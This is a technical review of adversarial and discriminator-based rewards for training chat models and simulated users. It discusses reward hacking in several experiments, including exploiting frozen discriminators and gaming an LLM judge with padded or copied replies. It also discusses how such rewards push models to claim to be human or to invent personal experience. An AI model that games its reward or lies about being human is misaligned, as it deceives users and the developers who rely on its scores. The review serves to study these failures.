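Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* that researchers largely abandoned adversarial training once large language models arrived. The same models later made it more practical. A generator can now write fluent replies before adversarial training begins, and a discriminator built on a pre-trained model doesn't have to learn the language from its training examples. GRPO also gives a steadier baseline by using a group of samples instead of one. The recent experiments made all these changes at once, so they don't show which mattered most.

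### Imitating GPT-5-Chat

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used adversarial training to make small models imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. They could collect its replies but not its token probabilities. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation, rewards a reply for resembling GPT-5-Chat's replies rather than a person's.

The discriminator started as a copy of the generator with a new output layer. For each of 200,000 prompts from public chatbot conversations, it received a reply from GPT-5-Chat and one from the generator, and it learned with the Bradley–Terry loss to score GPT-5-Chat's higher. In the first pass through the data, the generator learned to imitate GPT-5-Chat's replies while the discriminator learned to tell the two models apart. In the next two passes, the generator trained on the discriminator's scores with GRPO,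 and the discriminator kept training on the generator's new replies.

To test a frozen discriminator, Chi and colleagues trained the generator by imitation, trained a discriminator on its replies for two passes, and then stopped updating the discriminator. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the generator was exploiting the frozen discriminator with replies of up to 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for GPT-5-Chat. Chi and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator.

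That verdict is slightly too favorable. The average reply from their 7-billion-parameter model grew from 345 tokens before training to 414 after it, moving away from GPT-5-Chat's length. Updating the discriminator stopped the runaway growth, but the team still had to choose its final model only from versions whose replies were an acceptable length.

GPT-4o marked each reply and a reference answer out of 10. A score of 50 means equal marks, and each point above 50 is worth roughly a third of a mark. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on new prompts from the same source as the training data, and its average score on three other sets of prompts.

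| Training | Same source | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Full adversarial method | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Without the generator's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Both the generator and the discriminator needed the warm-up. Chi and colleagues explain that without imitation first, the generator's replies differed so much from GPT-5-Chat's that the discriminator could easily tell them apart, which is the saturation problem. An untrained discriminator gave too little useful feedback, and the generator ended up no better than it was after imitation.

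The choice of loss made a similar difference. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.9 with the Bradley–Terry loss, 47.9 with the usual loss for classifying single replies and 47.5 with imitation alone. An ideal discriminator would rank the replies to a prompt the same way under either loss. But the classification loss also requires replies to different prompts to share one scale, which GRPO doesn't need, so it may waste some of the discriminator's capacity.

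Using a larger discriminator lowered the generator's score. The 3-billion-parameter generator's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8 when it was paired with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, and the 7-billion-parameter generator's score fell by 0.3 when its discriminator was twice as large. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a discriminator can be too strong for its generator.

People also compared the models' replies. In almost all match-ups, they preferred the adversarially trained model more than half the time and the other model less than 30% of the time.

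### Why the generator may still leave things out

Even an ideal discriminator, updated constantly, doesn't push the generator equally hard towards everything in the reference replies. When the reward is the log ratio, the generator's average reward is

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{h(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $p$ is the current generator. This is the KL divergence from $h$ to $p$ with a minus sign, weighted by what the generator says. A reply it never gives contributes nothing to the sum.

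Suppose the generator drops reply A and keeps B and C in their human proportions. Its average reward falls from 0 to $\log 0.9=-0.105$, a mild penalty. Imitation training would give the same generator an infinite loss as soon as A appeared in the data.

Chi and colleagues show the effect in a toy experiment. The reference distribution had several peaks across ten possible outputs, but the generator could form only one. Imitation spread the generator's probability across all the outputs, including unlikely ones between the peaks, while adversarial training concentrated it on a peak the generator could match. They see this concentration as an advantage, and it probably is for a small model answering factual questions, where one good answer is enough. It is riskier in small talk, where relying on a few safe replies made early chatbots dull.

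### Simulating users

Gul and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of frozen and updated discriminators. Their model, UserLM-2.0, plays the user in conversations with an assistant, so developers can test assistants without recruiting people. It has to convey a given request over several messages while sounding like a real user.

The team started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and trained it by imitation on users' messages from WildChat. They then trained it with GRPO on the reward

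$$r=r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}}+r_{\text{naturalness}}+r_{\text{termination}})$$

The quality term is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts answering like an assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the request that the user conveys, and the termination term rewards ending the conversation at the right time. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise.

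The discriminator was a much smaller model, with 395 million parameters. It received the request and the user's messages, but not the assistant's replies. When it also received the replies, it could separate real and simulated conversations perfectly, because the replies in the two sets came from different assistants.

In early experiments with a frozen discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The team therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. They compared this with several alternatives, changing only the naturalness reward.

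| Naturalness reward | Pass rate | Strictest discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, updated | 71.8% | 9.4 |
| Discriminator, frozen | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| Language model rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0 |
| Language model picking the real conversation | 24.5% | 1.0 |
| None | 42.0% | 6.6 |
| No reinforcement learning, imitation only | 68.2% | 25.3 |

Rewarding the simulator with the frozen discriminator or either of the two language-model judges made it sound less natural than giving it no naturalness reward. When the team read conversations from the frozen-discriminator version, they found that it kept to a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns that reliably fooled its discriminator.

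The updated discriminator's 71.8% pass rate is only 3.6 points above the 68.2% that imitation had already achieved. The test is also lenient, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors gives it a score of at least 0.5. The detectors are Pangram, a commercial product that also catches machine-written essays; a discriminator trained on conversations from many simulators; and the strictest, which is trained afresh on only the simulator under test.

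Reinforcement learning made the simulator easier to tell from a person by two of three measures. The general discriminator's average score fell from 50.7 to 36.1, and the strictest discriminator's fell from 25.3 to 9.4, compared with 96.4 for real conversations. Only Pangram's average score rose, from 50.7 to 59.2. The simulator did get better at its task. The share of conversations that passed, conveyed at least 80% of the request, ended properly and had no basic faults rose from 27.8% to 46.2%.

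Conflict between the rewards doesn't seem to explain the drop. A version trained without the coverage and termination rewards had the highest pass rate, 81.2%, but scored only 2.7 with the strictest discriminator. The yes-or-no reward may be partly responsible, because it gives the full reward to any conversation that passes and nothing extra for variety. A simulator can pass by repeating a few convincing patterns, which a fresh discriminator will then learn to recognise. The discriminator may also detect wordiness, since UserLM-2.0 used a median of 59 words for each part of its request, compared with 34 for real users.

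The experiment is strong evidence against frozen discriminators and much weaker evidence that updated ones make a generator more human than imitation does.

### Replaying earlier replies

A discriminator retrained only on the generator's latest replies can lose its ability to detect earlier faults. Suppose the generator invents facts, the discriminator gives those replies low scores, and the generator switches to unhelpful refusals. The discriminator then gets no new examples of invented facts, so its scores for them may drift upwards until the generator goes back to inventing facts. The two networks can repeat this cycle without either improving.

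A common remedy is to keep some old replies in the discriminator's training data. UserLM-2.0's discriminator took half of each new training set from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in the run. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Chi's method. They kept a pool of the latest 4,096 comparisons, enough for 16 training steps, and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. The generator still learned only from new replies.

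Mixing in old replies changes what the score measures. If a share $\rho$ of the negative examples comes from older versions, the ideal score is, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$\log\frac{h(y)}{(1-\rho)\,g_{\text{now}}(y)+\rho\,g_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

where $h$ now stands for GPT-5-Chat's probabilities. In Ma and colleagues' example, GPT-5-Chat uses one kind of reply 80% of the time and another 20%, while the generator has just swung to the reverse. Without old replies, the scores differ by 2.77. If recent versions used each kind half the time and supply half the negatives, the gap shrinks to 2.01, so the reward reacts less to a temporary swing. GRPO's rescaling would cancel that change if there were only two kinds of reply, but with more kinds the pool can alter their relative scores.

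Going back too far can even reverse their order. Suppose the trader's generator has overshot and now gives A 5% of the time, B 5% and C 90%.

| Reply | Human share | Score, new replies only | Score, half from the original generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattering | 10% | +0.69 | −1.01 |
| B, candid | 20% | +1.39 | −0.12 |
| C, a shrug | 70% | −0.25 | +0.34 |

The up-to-date discriminator pushes the generator back towards A and B. The discriminator trained with a pool of old replies still lowers the reward for flattery, which the generator has already given up, and rewards it for shrugging even more. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool brings the reward closer to the ideal one if it reduces variance by more than the square of the bias it adds. A short pool helps because the generator changes little in 16 steps, so the old replies add little bias.

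The experiments used two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, each trained with three random seeds. Three language models judged their replies to four sets of prompts. The pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over Chi's method, and scores improved in all 24 combinations of model, judge and prompt set. Because these combinations share prompts and replies, they are much weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would be.

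The study also checks Chi and colleagues' results. Their method beat imitation again, but for the Qwen model the advantage ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the judge.

In one run, the pool also made the discriminator more stable. Its accuracy on new replies fell below 50% once with the pool and six times without it, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.068 instead of 0.087. The discriminator averaged about 90% accuracy with or without the pool, so the generators' replies were still easy to tell from GPT-5-Chat's, yet the generators kept improving. High discriminator accuracy doesn't stop a generator from learning as long as the discriminator can rank the generator's replies against each other.

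### Limiting extreme rewards

Log-odds avoid saturation but are unbounded, so a single confident mistake can have a large effect. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) clips each token's score to a fixed range before averaging. Suppose 19 tokens score +0.5 and one scores −20. The average is −0.53, which would mark the whole answer as bad. Clipping scores at −2 raises the average to +0.38.

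They also replayed the 50 most recent batches and updated the discriminator three times for each generator update. To stop the discriminator from relying on style, they counted the generator's answers as positive examples when the final result matched the expert's. This works for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which they tested, but not for consoling replies, which have no final answer to compare.

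Training was much less stable when the discriminator scored answers in smaller pieces. On school mathematics problems, one model solved 85.8% after training with one score per answer, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens and 38.4% with a score for every token, compared with 70.1% after imitation alone. More scores mean more chances for error, and knowing which words were at fault didn't help enough to make up for it. Li's team had found per-fragment rewards helpful in 2017, but they used Monte Carlo search, which is slower and more reliable.

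Fanconi and colleagues also warn that the discriminator's accuracy can be misleading. A fall towards 50% can mean that the generator's answers have become more convincing or that the discriminator has become worse at classifying them. They treat the fall as progress only if the generator's answers are also improving.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose about 200 formulas for turning the log ratio $x$ into a reward, and tested each on a simple video game. The winner was

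$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)\,\big(\tanh x+1\big)$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. It would give the trader's A, B and C about 0.01, 0.07 and 0.86. On the game used for the search, agents trained with it scored 12.5% higher than with the best existing formula, and it also did well on other games and simulated robots. Chirra and colleagues suspect that the limits help, but a plain sigmoid has the same limits and did worse. The new formula gives almost nothing to clearly poor actions, which seems to matter as well.

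Nobody has shown that this formula works for dialogue. Limits alone would not have prevented the collapse in the trader's case either, because C has the highest reward under all of these formulas.

### Learning from pairs instead of scores

*DIAL* avoids reinforcement learning against the discriminator altogether. It uses the discriminator to choose between replies, then trains the generator on the choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The equation for the best generator under a KL penalty expresses a reply's reward through its probabilities, $r(y)=\beta\log\big(p^*(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ plus a constant. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss removes the constant and leaves

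$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. The generator can minimise this directly, without sampling replies or receiving scores during the update.

DIAL trained simulated users for Ash, a mental health chatbot. In each round, it generated conversations and trained a discriminator to tell them from real ones. It picked the two user messages in a conversation that did most to reveal that it was simulated, and had the simulator write eight alternatives to each. The alternative that the discriminator scored as most realistic became the preferred reply. DIAL kept a preference pair only if the preferred message made the conversation look more real and the rejected one made it look less real. After a DPO update, the next round began with new conversations.

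The team argue that this prevents reward hacking because the simulator learns from a fixed set of comparisons between messages it had already written, rather than optimising continuously against the discriminator, which is replaced before the next round. This should at least slow reward hacking, since a strange message can win a comparison only if the simulator happens to sample it. But the team didn't run a policy-gradient version for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

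Unlike Ma and colleagues, who included old replies, they trained each discriminator only on the newest simulator's conversations. Forgetting is probably less of a problem with three rounds and a full training run for each discriminator than with hundreds of small updates.

DIAL also reversed a collapse in diversity that imitation training had caused. Increasing the imitation data from 40,000 to 160,000 conversations lowered the share of distinct word pairs in a simulated user's messages from 0.78 to 0.73, compared with 0.87 for real users. Three rounds of DIAL raised the share to 0.84. On a public dataset of booking conversations, more than one pass of imitation training made the simulator repeat identical sentences, and DIAL avoided this.

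Team members who compared real and simulated conversations side by side picked the real one 67% of the time before DIAL and 55% after three rounds (guessing would give 50%). Simulated conversations also became harder for the discriminators to detect, though less so when the conversations were long. When the discriminators were given ten turns, the correlation between their predictions and the correct labels fell from 0.80 to 0.34; when they were given only one, it fell to 0.06. The simulated users still varied their phrasing less than real ones.

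## What a reward for sounding human leaves out

Suppose the discriminator is ideal and the generator matches the people in the corpus exactly. The lucky trader gets the candid reply B only half as often as before training, and usually gets the shrug, reply C. The flattering reply A is also rarer, but only because these people seldom flatter. Every reply scores 0.5, so the reward does not favour B over C.

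### The limits of the corpus

The generator's replies are now, on average, only as good as those in the corpus. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, describes this limit in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. The essay discusses Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, which trains an agent until a simple classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from an expert's. The agent never outperforms the expert, and it copies every quirk that the classifier can measure.

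In conversation, those quirks include mistakes, ignorance and rudeness. Saleh and colleagues trained a chatbot by imitation on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat, and it swore in 1.5% of its replies to test messages. Adding a penalty for toxic language cut this by more than two thirds. A discriminator's reward would have worked against this by encouraging the generator to swear more. If people in the corpus swear in 1.5% of replies and the generator in only 0.5%, a reply with a swear word gains $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ in log ratio.

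The discriminator can also penalize the generator for knowing more than the people in the corpus. If none of them could explain how the trader's profits are taxed, a correct explanation is evidence that a machine wrote the response.

Developers can choose better people to imitate. If the reference replies came from good financial advisers, B would be common and the discriminator would reward it. Christiano adds that the people giving the demonstrations can use AI tools, so the standard can be higher than what an unaided person could meet. But somebody has to decide whose replies are good enough to include, and the discriminator can't make that judgement.

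### Claims to be human

People mention their jobs, pets and holidays, so a generator that learns from them does too. One of Saleh's chatbots told a user that it was a reservoir engineer, and then that it was on the first day of its vacation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) report that their model replied "I've got a cat too. She's very cute." to somebody whose cat had run away. They describe this as empathy, which is reasonable for a model that is supposed to predict what a person would say, but the same reply from an assistant would be a lie.

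Neither team used a discriminator, so these claims came from imitating people. A discriminator would make them harder to remove. Suppose a user asks whether they are talking to a person. In the corpus, 99% of people say yes and 0.1% jokingly claim to be a program, while the generator gives each answer half the time. The log ratio of corpus frequency to generator frequency is $\ln(0.99/0.5)=0.68$ for the lie and $\ln(0.001/0.5)=-6.2$ for the truth.

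Invented experience can do more harm than flattery. If the agent told the trader "I quit my job to trade two years ago and never looked back", the trader might treat this made-up story as evidence that the plan works.

Developers could add reference replies in which the speaker admits to being an AI, since the discriminator rewards whatever the references contain. They could also enforce honesty about identity with a separate rule. Either way, they would give up part of the original goal of passing for human.

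### When the generator can't match people

Real generators don't match people exactly, and Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* that the closest imitation may be useless. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as a person does. The robot would be hardest to distinguish from the person if it knocked the blocks over every time.

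The discriminator's formula gives the same result. No person takes 10 seconds, so a slow success scores 0. If the robot always fails, a failure scores $0.05/(0.05+1)=0.048$. The discriminator still classifies 97.5% of attempts correctly, but GRPO would rescale the small gap between 0.048 and 0 into a full-sized update towards failing.

The same could happen in conversation if a generator's sound advice is always slightly too tidy for a person, but its "lol idk" is indistinguishable from a person's. The reward would then favour "lol idk", even if nine in ten people in the corpus give sound advice. Similarly, in Li's 2017 experiment, randomly sampled replies fooled the evaluator most often, although many were incoherent.

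To fix this, Christiano proposes in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the person become easier to imitate. The person must still complete the task, but tries to be mistaken for the machine while the machine tries to be mistaken for the person. The person would learn to stack the blocks slowly, and the robot could then succeed without being recognized as the machine.

This works only for tasks that the person and the robot can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the robot can't learn to do so by this method. The person also has to understand what the discriminator is detecting and adjust to it, which takes a lot of work. The equivalent for an assistant would be having people write sound advice in a plain style that the generator can reproduce. Chi's team may have had a similar advantage when they used GPT-5-Chat's replies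 as the reference, since a model can probably copy another model's style more easily than a person's.

A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion, replied to both essays that a good enough predictor will learn every human behaviour it is able to learn. On this view, wanting the robot to succeed slowly means wanting something other than imitation, and meeting halfway does no better than imitating people directly. The reply is stronger for generators trained by prediction than for those trained against a discriminator, because prediction penalises a generator for leaving out the sound advice that people give, while a discriminator penalises it for giving that advice in a way that no person would.

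Another participant objected that a model of people must also capture irrelevant details, such as their biases and the memories an image happens to trigger. A system that pursues a goal can ignore whatever doesn't affect that goal.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend human behaviour as a target. They argue that an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, and that no person has ever gained total control over humanity. An AI that did so and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation and easy to recognise as one. Their argument concerns extinction and models trained by prediction, so it gives little reason to expect good advice from an imitator, and a generator that imitates a person perfectly can still tell the trader to quit.

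Current language models can write almost any sentence a person can, so the gap is narrower than the robot's. But a newly trained discriminator could still easily detect UserLM-2.0, so the gap hasn't closed.

### Why small differences can dominate

A discriminator learns to use whatever best separates the two sets of replies, whether or not it matters to users. Suppose people leave out the final full stop in 60% of their replies and the generator in 5%, while 95% of people's replies and 90% of the generator's fit the message. If the two features are independent, their log ratios add up. Dropping the full stop then raises the reward by

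$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.05}-\ln\frac{0.40}{0.95}=3.35$$

and replacing an irrelevant reply with a relevant one raises it by

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90}-\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}=0.75$$

The generator therefore gains over four times as much from changing its punctuation as from answering the question. Once it drops full stops as often as people do, an updated discriminator will stop rewarding the change and rely on other differences. The generator may not learn to give relevant answers until it has also matched people on length, spelling and formatting.

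Like GPTZero, a discriminator may rely on differences other than the ones people notice. In a 2017 experiment by Bruni and Fernández, described in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), people judged whether 900 passages of dialogue were real or machine-made, and their judgements agreed very little with a discriminator's.

Developers can influence what the generator learns by choosing what the discriminator receives. A discriminator that receives only the reply can judge its style but not whether it answers the message. One that receives the whole conversation can also detect repetition and contradictions. If developers remove punctuation from the discriminator's input or cut all replies to the same length, the reward does nothing to keep the generator's punctuation or length close to people's.

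Giving the discriminator extra information can also teach the generator something that developers didn't reward directly. UserLM-2.0's discriminator could compare the messages with the user's request, which real users convey almost in full. Gul and colleagues suggest that this is why a version trained without a reward for conveying the request still conveyed 89.8% of it, compared with 76.0% after imitation alone.

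### When sounding human is the goal

Human faults are useful in a simulated user. To test an agent's financial advice, developers need a simulated trader who is delighted by some advice and annoyed by other advice. A language model that is only told to play the trader may thank the agent for both.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, show why this matters when an agent trains with simulated users. They prove that the gap between an agent's average total reward with real users and with simulated ones is at most

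$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $H$ is the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn and $\delta_i$ measures how far the simulated user's behaviour at turn $i$ differs from a real user's. In a ten-turn conversation, an error at the first turn counts ten times as much as one at the last, because it can affect everything that follows. This is an upper limit, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

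They then trained a small agent to edit documents and help with mathematics. The simulated user was either a language model given instructions or the same model after imitation training.

| Agent's training | Editing score (BLEU) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| With the instructed simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With the imitation-trained simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the instructed simulator made the agent worse at editing than no training. The team say that such simulators often accept wrong answers or reveal the right one, and that agents learn to exploit this. But the better simulator learned from conversations in which a much larger language model played the user. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of simulator matters, but not that imitating real people makes a simulator better.

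### Rewarding a match with the real reply

Gandhi and colleagues compared ways of training a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of a conversation. They used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written by people, and split its 11,118 training dialogues into 76,052 examples. Only some versions of the model wrote out their reasoning before replying.

For one kind of reward, a language model compared the generated reply with the real one. It gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the same information. The alternative was to make the real reply more probable. Without reasoning, that is ordinary imitation training. With reasoning $z$, the probability of the real reply $y$ in context $x$ is an average over all the reasoning the model might write, which is impractical to calculate. The team instead maximised a lower bound:

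$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

Training on this bound teaches the model to predict the real reply from its reasoning, and uses reinforcement learning to favour reasoning that makes the real reply more probable.

Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each version with the real ones, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply.

| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
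|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real reply, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, yet the models didn't win a single comparison. The reasoning model beat plain imitation by 2.5 points, but that difference is too small to mean much with 100 replies and two annotators.

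The models trained on the judge's reward wrote very long replies, repeated details of the conversation, asked needless questions and copied recent lines word for word. Some offered several possible replies in parentheses, which raised the chance that one would match. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks, but new ones appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the team couldn't afford to use for training.

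The choice of reward made these tricks likely. The judge was the same small model the team was training, and neither of its criteria measured whether the reply sounded human. The team had considered scoring style and intention, but dropped both because even Opus's scores for each correlated with people's at only about 0.35.

### Using a Turing test as the reward

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, asked the judge a different question. It received a user's earlier conversations, the current one and two possible next messages, one real and one generated, in random order. It then rated which message the user had written, on a scale where 1 meant certainly the real one, 7 certainly the generated one and 4 a toss-up. The reward was

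$$r=\frac{\min\{s,5\}-1}{6}$$

where $s$ is the rating. A toss-up earns 0.5, and ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The team added this cap because in early runs the simulator had learned to write messages that the judge found much more human than the real ones.

The judge was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, about 50 times as large as the simulator. It had instructions to consider what the message was responding to, what the user wanted to achieve, and whether the style and length fitted the user. It also had to penalise text copied from the user's history, and not reward polished prose unless the user wrote that way. A separate penalty applied to chat messages shorter than 0.6 times or longer than 1.4 times the length of the real message.

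The team trained the simulator first by imitation and then on this reward with GRPO. They trained one version on PRISM, a collection of chats between assistants and people in 75 countries, and another on Reddit discussions. They then recruited 360 people to pick the real user's message from pairs of one real and one generated message, which gave 600 judgements for each version in the table. The table shows how often people picked the generated message.

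| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real message | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The margins of error are about 5 or 6 points. On chat, the Turing reward did significantly better than both imitation and the similarity reward. On Reddit, it clearly beat imitation but did not clearly beat the similarity reward.

A perfect imitation would score 50%, so a higher score isn't always better. By that standard, people already couldn't tell the imitation-trained chat simulator from real users. The Turing-trained simulator scored 57%, which means it fitted people's idea of the user better than the user's own messages did. This suggests its messages were a little too typical, a mild form of the problem the cap was meant to prevent.

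The human judges may also have missed differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, usually matched or beat them at finding the real message. It too rated the Turing-trained simulator the most human of the versions tested.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gul's team, whose simulators became less natural when a language model judged them. Wang and Zhang gave their judge detailed instructions and the user's history, capped the reward, and added a length penalty. They didn't test these features separately, so it isn't clear which prevented a collapse. The judge stayed fixed throughout training, like a frozen discriminator, and Wang and Zhang acknowledge that a simulator could learn to exploit its blind spots.

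Their similarity reward also compared the content of generated and real messages, but it avoided the collapse that Gandhi's team saw. It penalized unsupported content as well as length, so rewarding a match with the real message doesn't have to lead to rambling.

Wang and Zhang's team also tried Gandhi's method, which rewards reasoning that makes the real message more probable, and it did worse than the Turing reward by Sonnet's ratings. But they left out the part of the method that trains the model to predict the message itself, because training was more stable without it, so the comparison doesn't show that a Turing reward beats the full method.

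A simulator that learns to write like a particular person could also help somebody impersonate them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that it could produce fake messages or make fraud easier, and recommend watermarks and better detectors of machine-written text. A developer could use such a detector as the next discriminator and train a simulator to evade it.

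## Combining the two rewards and choosing between them

In the lucky trader's case, raters rank the flattering reply A first, and a discriminator trained on casual chat ranks the shrug, reply C, first. Both rank the candid reply B second, so a combination of the two rewards might favour B even though neither reward does alone. Developers who train on ratings with a KL penalty already use a weak form of this combination, because the penalty rewards imitation.

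### How the KL penalty rewards imitation

Splitting the logarithm in the KL-penalised objective gives

$$\sum_y p(y)\big[r(y)+\beta\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

The generator therefore trains on the raters' score plus $\beta$ times the log probability of the reply under the reference model. The added term is an imitation reward because it is highest for the replies that the reference model gives most often, which it usually learned from example replies. The last sum rewards variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty the best generator would give only the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward were perfectly accurate.

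With $\beta=1$, the imitation term lowers A's score by 0.69, B's by 0.92 and C's by 2.30. A's score falls least because the reference model already produces flattering replies half the time.

The full KL penalty contributes $\beta\,(\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)-\log p(y))$ for each reply $y$. The log-odds of an ideal, constantly updated discriminator are $\log h(y)-\log p(y)$, where $h(y)$ is the probability that a person gives the reply. The two expressions have the same form, so the discriminator acts as a KL penalty that pulls the generator towards the people in the corpus instead of the reference model.

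A KL penalty uses $p_{\text{ref}}$, which we can compute exactly. A discriminator has to estimate the ratio from samples because $h$ has no known formula, and its estimate may be wrong. However, a discriminator can correct faults that the reference model picked up, such as wordiness, while a KL penalty tends to preserve them.

Yu and colleagues describe a design that makes the connection explicit. It builds the generator's known probability into the discriminator:

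$$D(y)=\frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{R(y)}+p(y)}$$

The network then only has to learn $R$, and the best $R$ is $\log h(y)$, the human counterpart of $\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Unlike an ordinary discriminator's score, it remains valid when the generator changes. But estimates for long sequences are noisy, and the design comes from work on robots and games.

Suppose the trader's developers add the raters' score to the discriminator's log-odds and keep a KL penalty with $\beta=1$. By the earlier derivation, the best generator's probabilities are then proportional to $\sqrt{e^{r(y)}\,h(y)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$.

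| Reply | Ratings and KL penalty | Updated discriminator alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattering | 64% | 10% | 40% |
| B, candid | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| C, a shrug | 2% | 70% | 19% |

B is now narrowly the most common reply because the errors of the two rewards partly cancel. But this result is fragile. Tripling the weight on the raters' score would raise A to 57%, and the errors would not cancel at all if the people in the corpus flattered as much as raters like to be flattered.

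Training on human ratings may already involve some imitation. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) argues that training on comparisons amounts to imitating the replies that raters chose. But machines usually write both replies in each comparison, and imitating those replies won't make an agent sound human.

### Adding or multiplying

When developers add rewards, the scale of each one matters, because a score between 0 and 1 has little influence next to one that ranges from −10 to 10. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes the dialogue agent Sparrow, deals with this by standardising Sparrow's two scores, one for following rules and one for what people preferred, before adding them.

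Rescaling doesn't stop a generator from collecting whichever reward is easier to get. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which training added a reward for using the right language to the reward for solving a problem. Wrong answers in the right language received 44% to 82% of all the reward. The next phase of training gave the language reward only to correct answers.

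Multiplying the rewards has a similar effect, since a product is small whenever either score is close to zero. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used multiplication to control length. They multiplied each reply's reward by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the reply's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the replies sampled for the same prompt and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha=0.33$, a reply of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A bad reply has little reward to begin with, so it gains little from being short.

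Training an 8-billion-parameter chat model on a reward model's scores alone doubled the average length of its replies on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the length factor, replies averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score was slightly higher, at 92.8 compared with 90.6. When Li, Lou and colleagues instead added a length term to the reward, the generator quickly learned to produce short outputs and did worse at its task at every weight they tried.

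Multiplying the two rewards works only if neither can be negative. If a reward model gives two bad replies −1 each, and a discriminator gives one a 0.9 chance of being human and the other 0.1, the products are −0.9 and −0.1, so the reply that seems less human gets the higher combined reward. Bradley–Terry scores also have an arbitrary zero point. For their chat experiments, Li and Lou's team therefore converted the gap between a reply's score and a reference reply's score into the predicted chance, between 0 and 1, that the reply beats the reference.

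The next table does the same for the trader, with B as the reference reply and the discriminator's scores from before training.

| Reply | Chance of beating B | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattering | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| B, candid | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| C, a shrug | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.18 |

C wins easily on the sum and narrowly on the product. A gate, which gives no reward to replies below some minimum, would put B first if that minimum were a 0.4 chance of beating B. The raters' score would then exclude C, the shrug, and the discriminator's score would lower the reward for the flattery.

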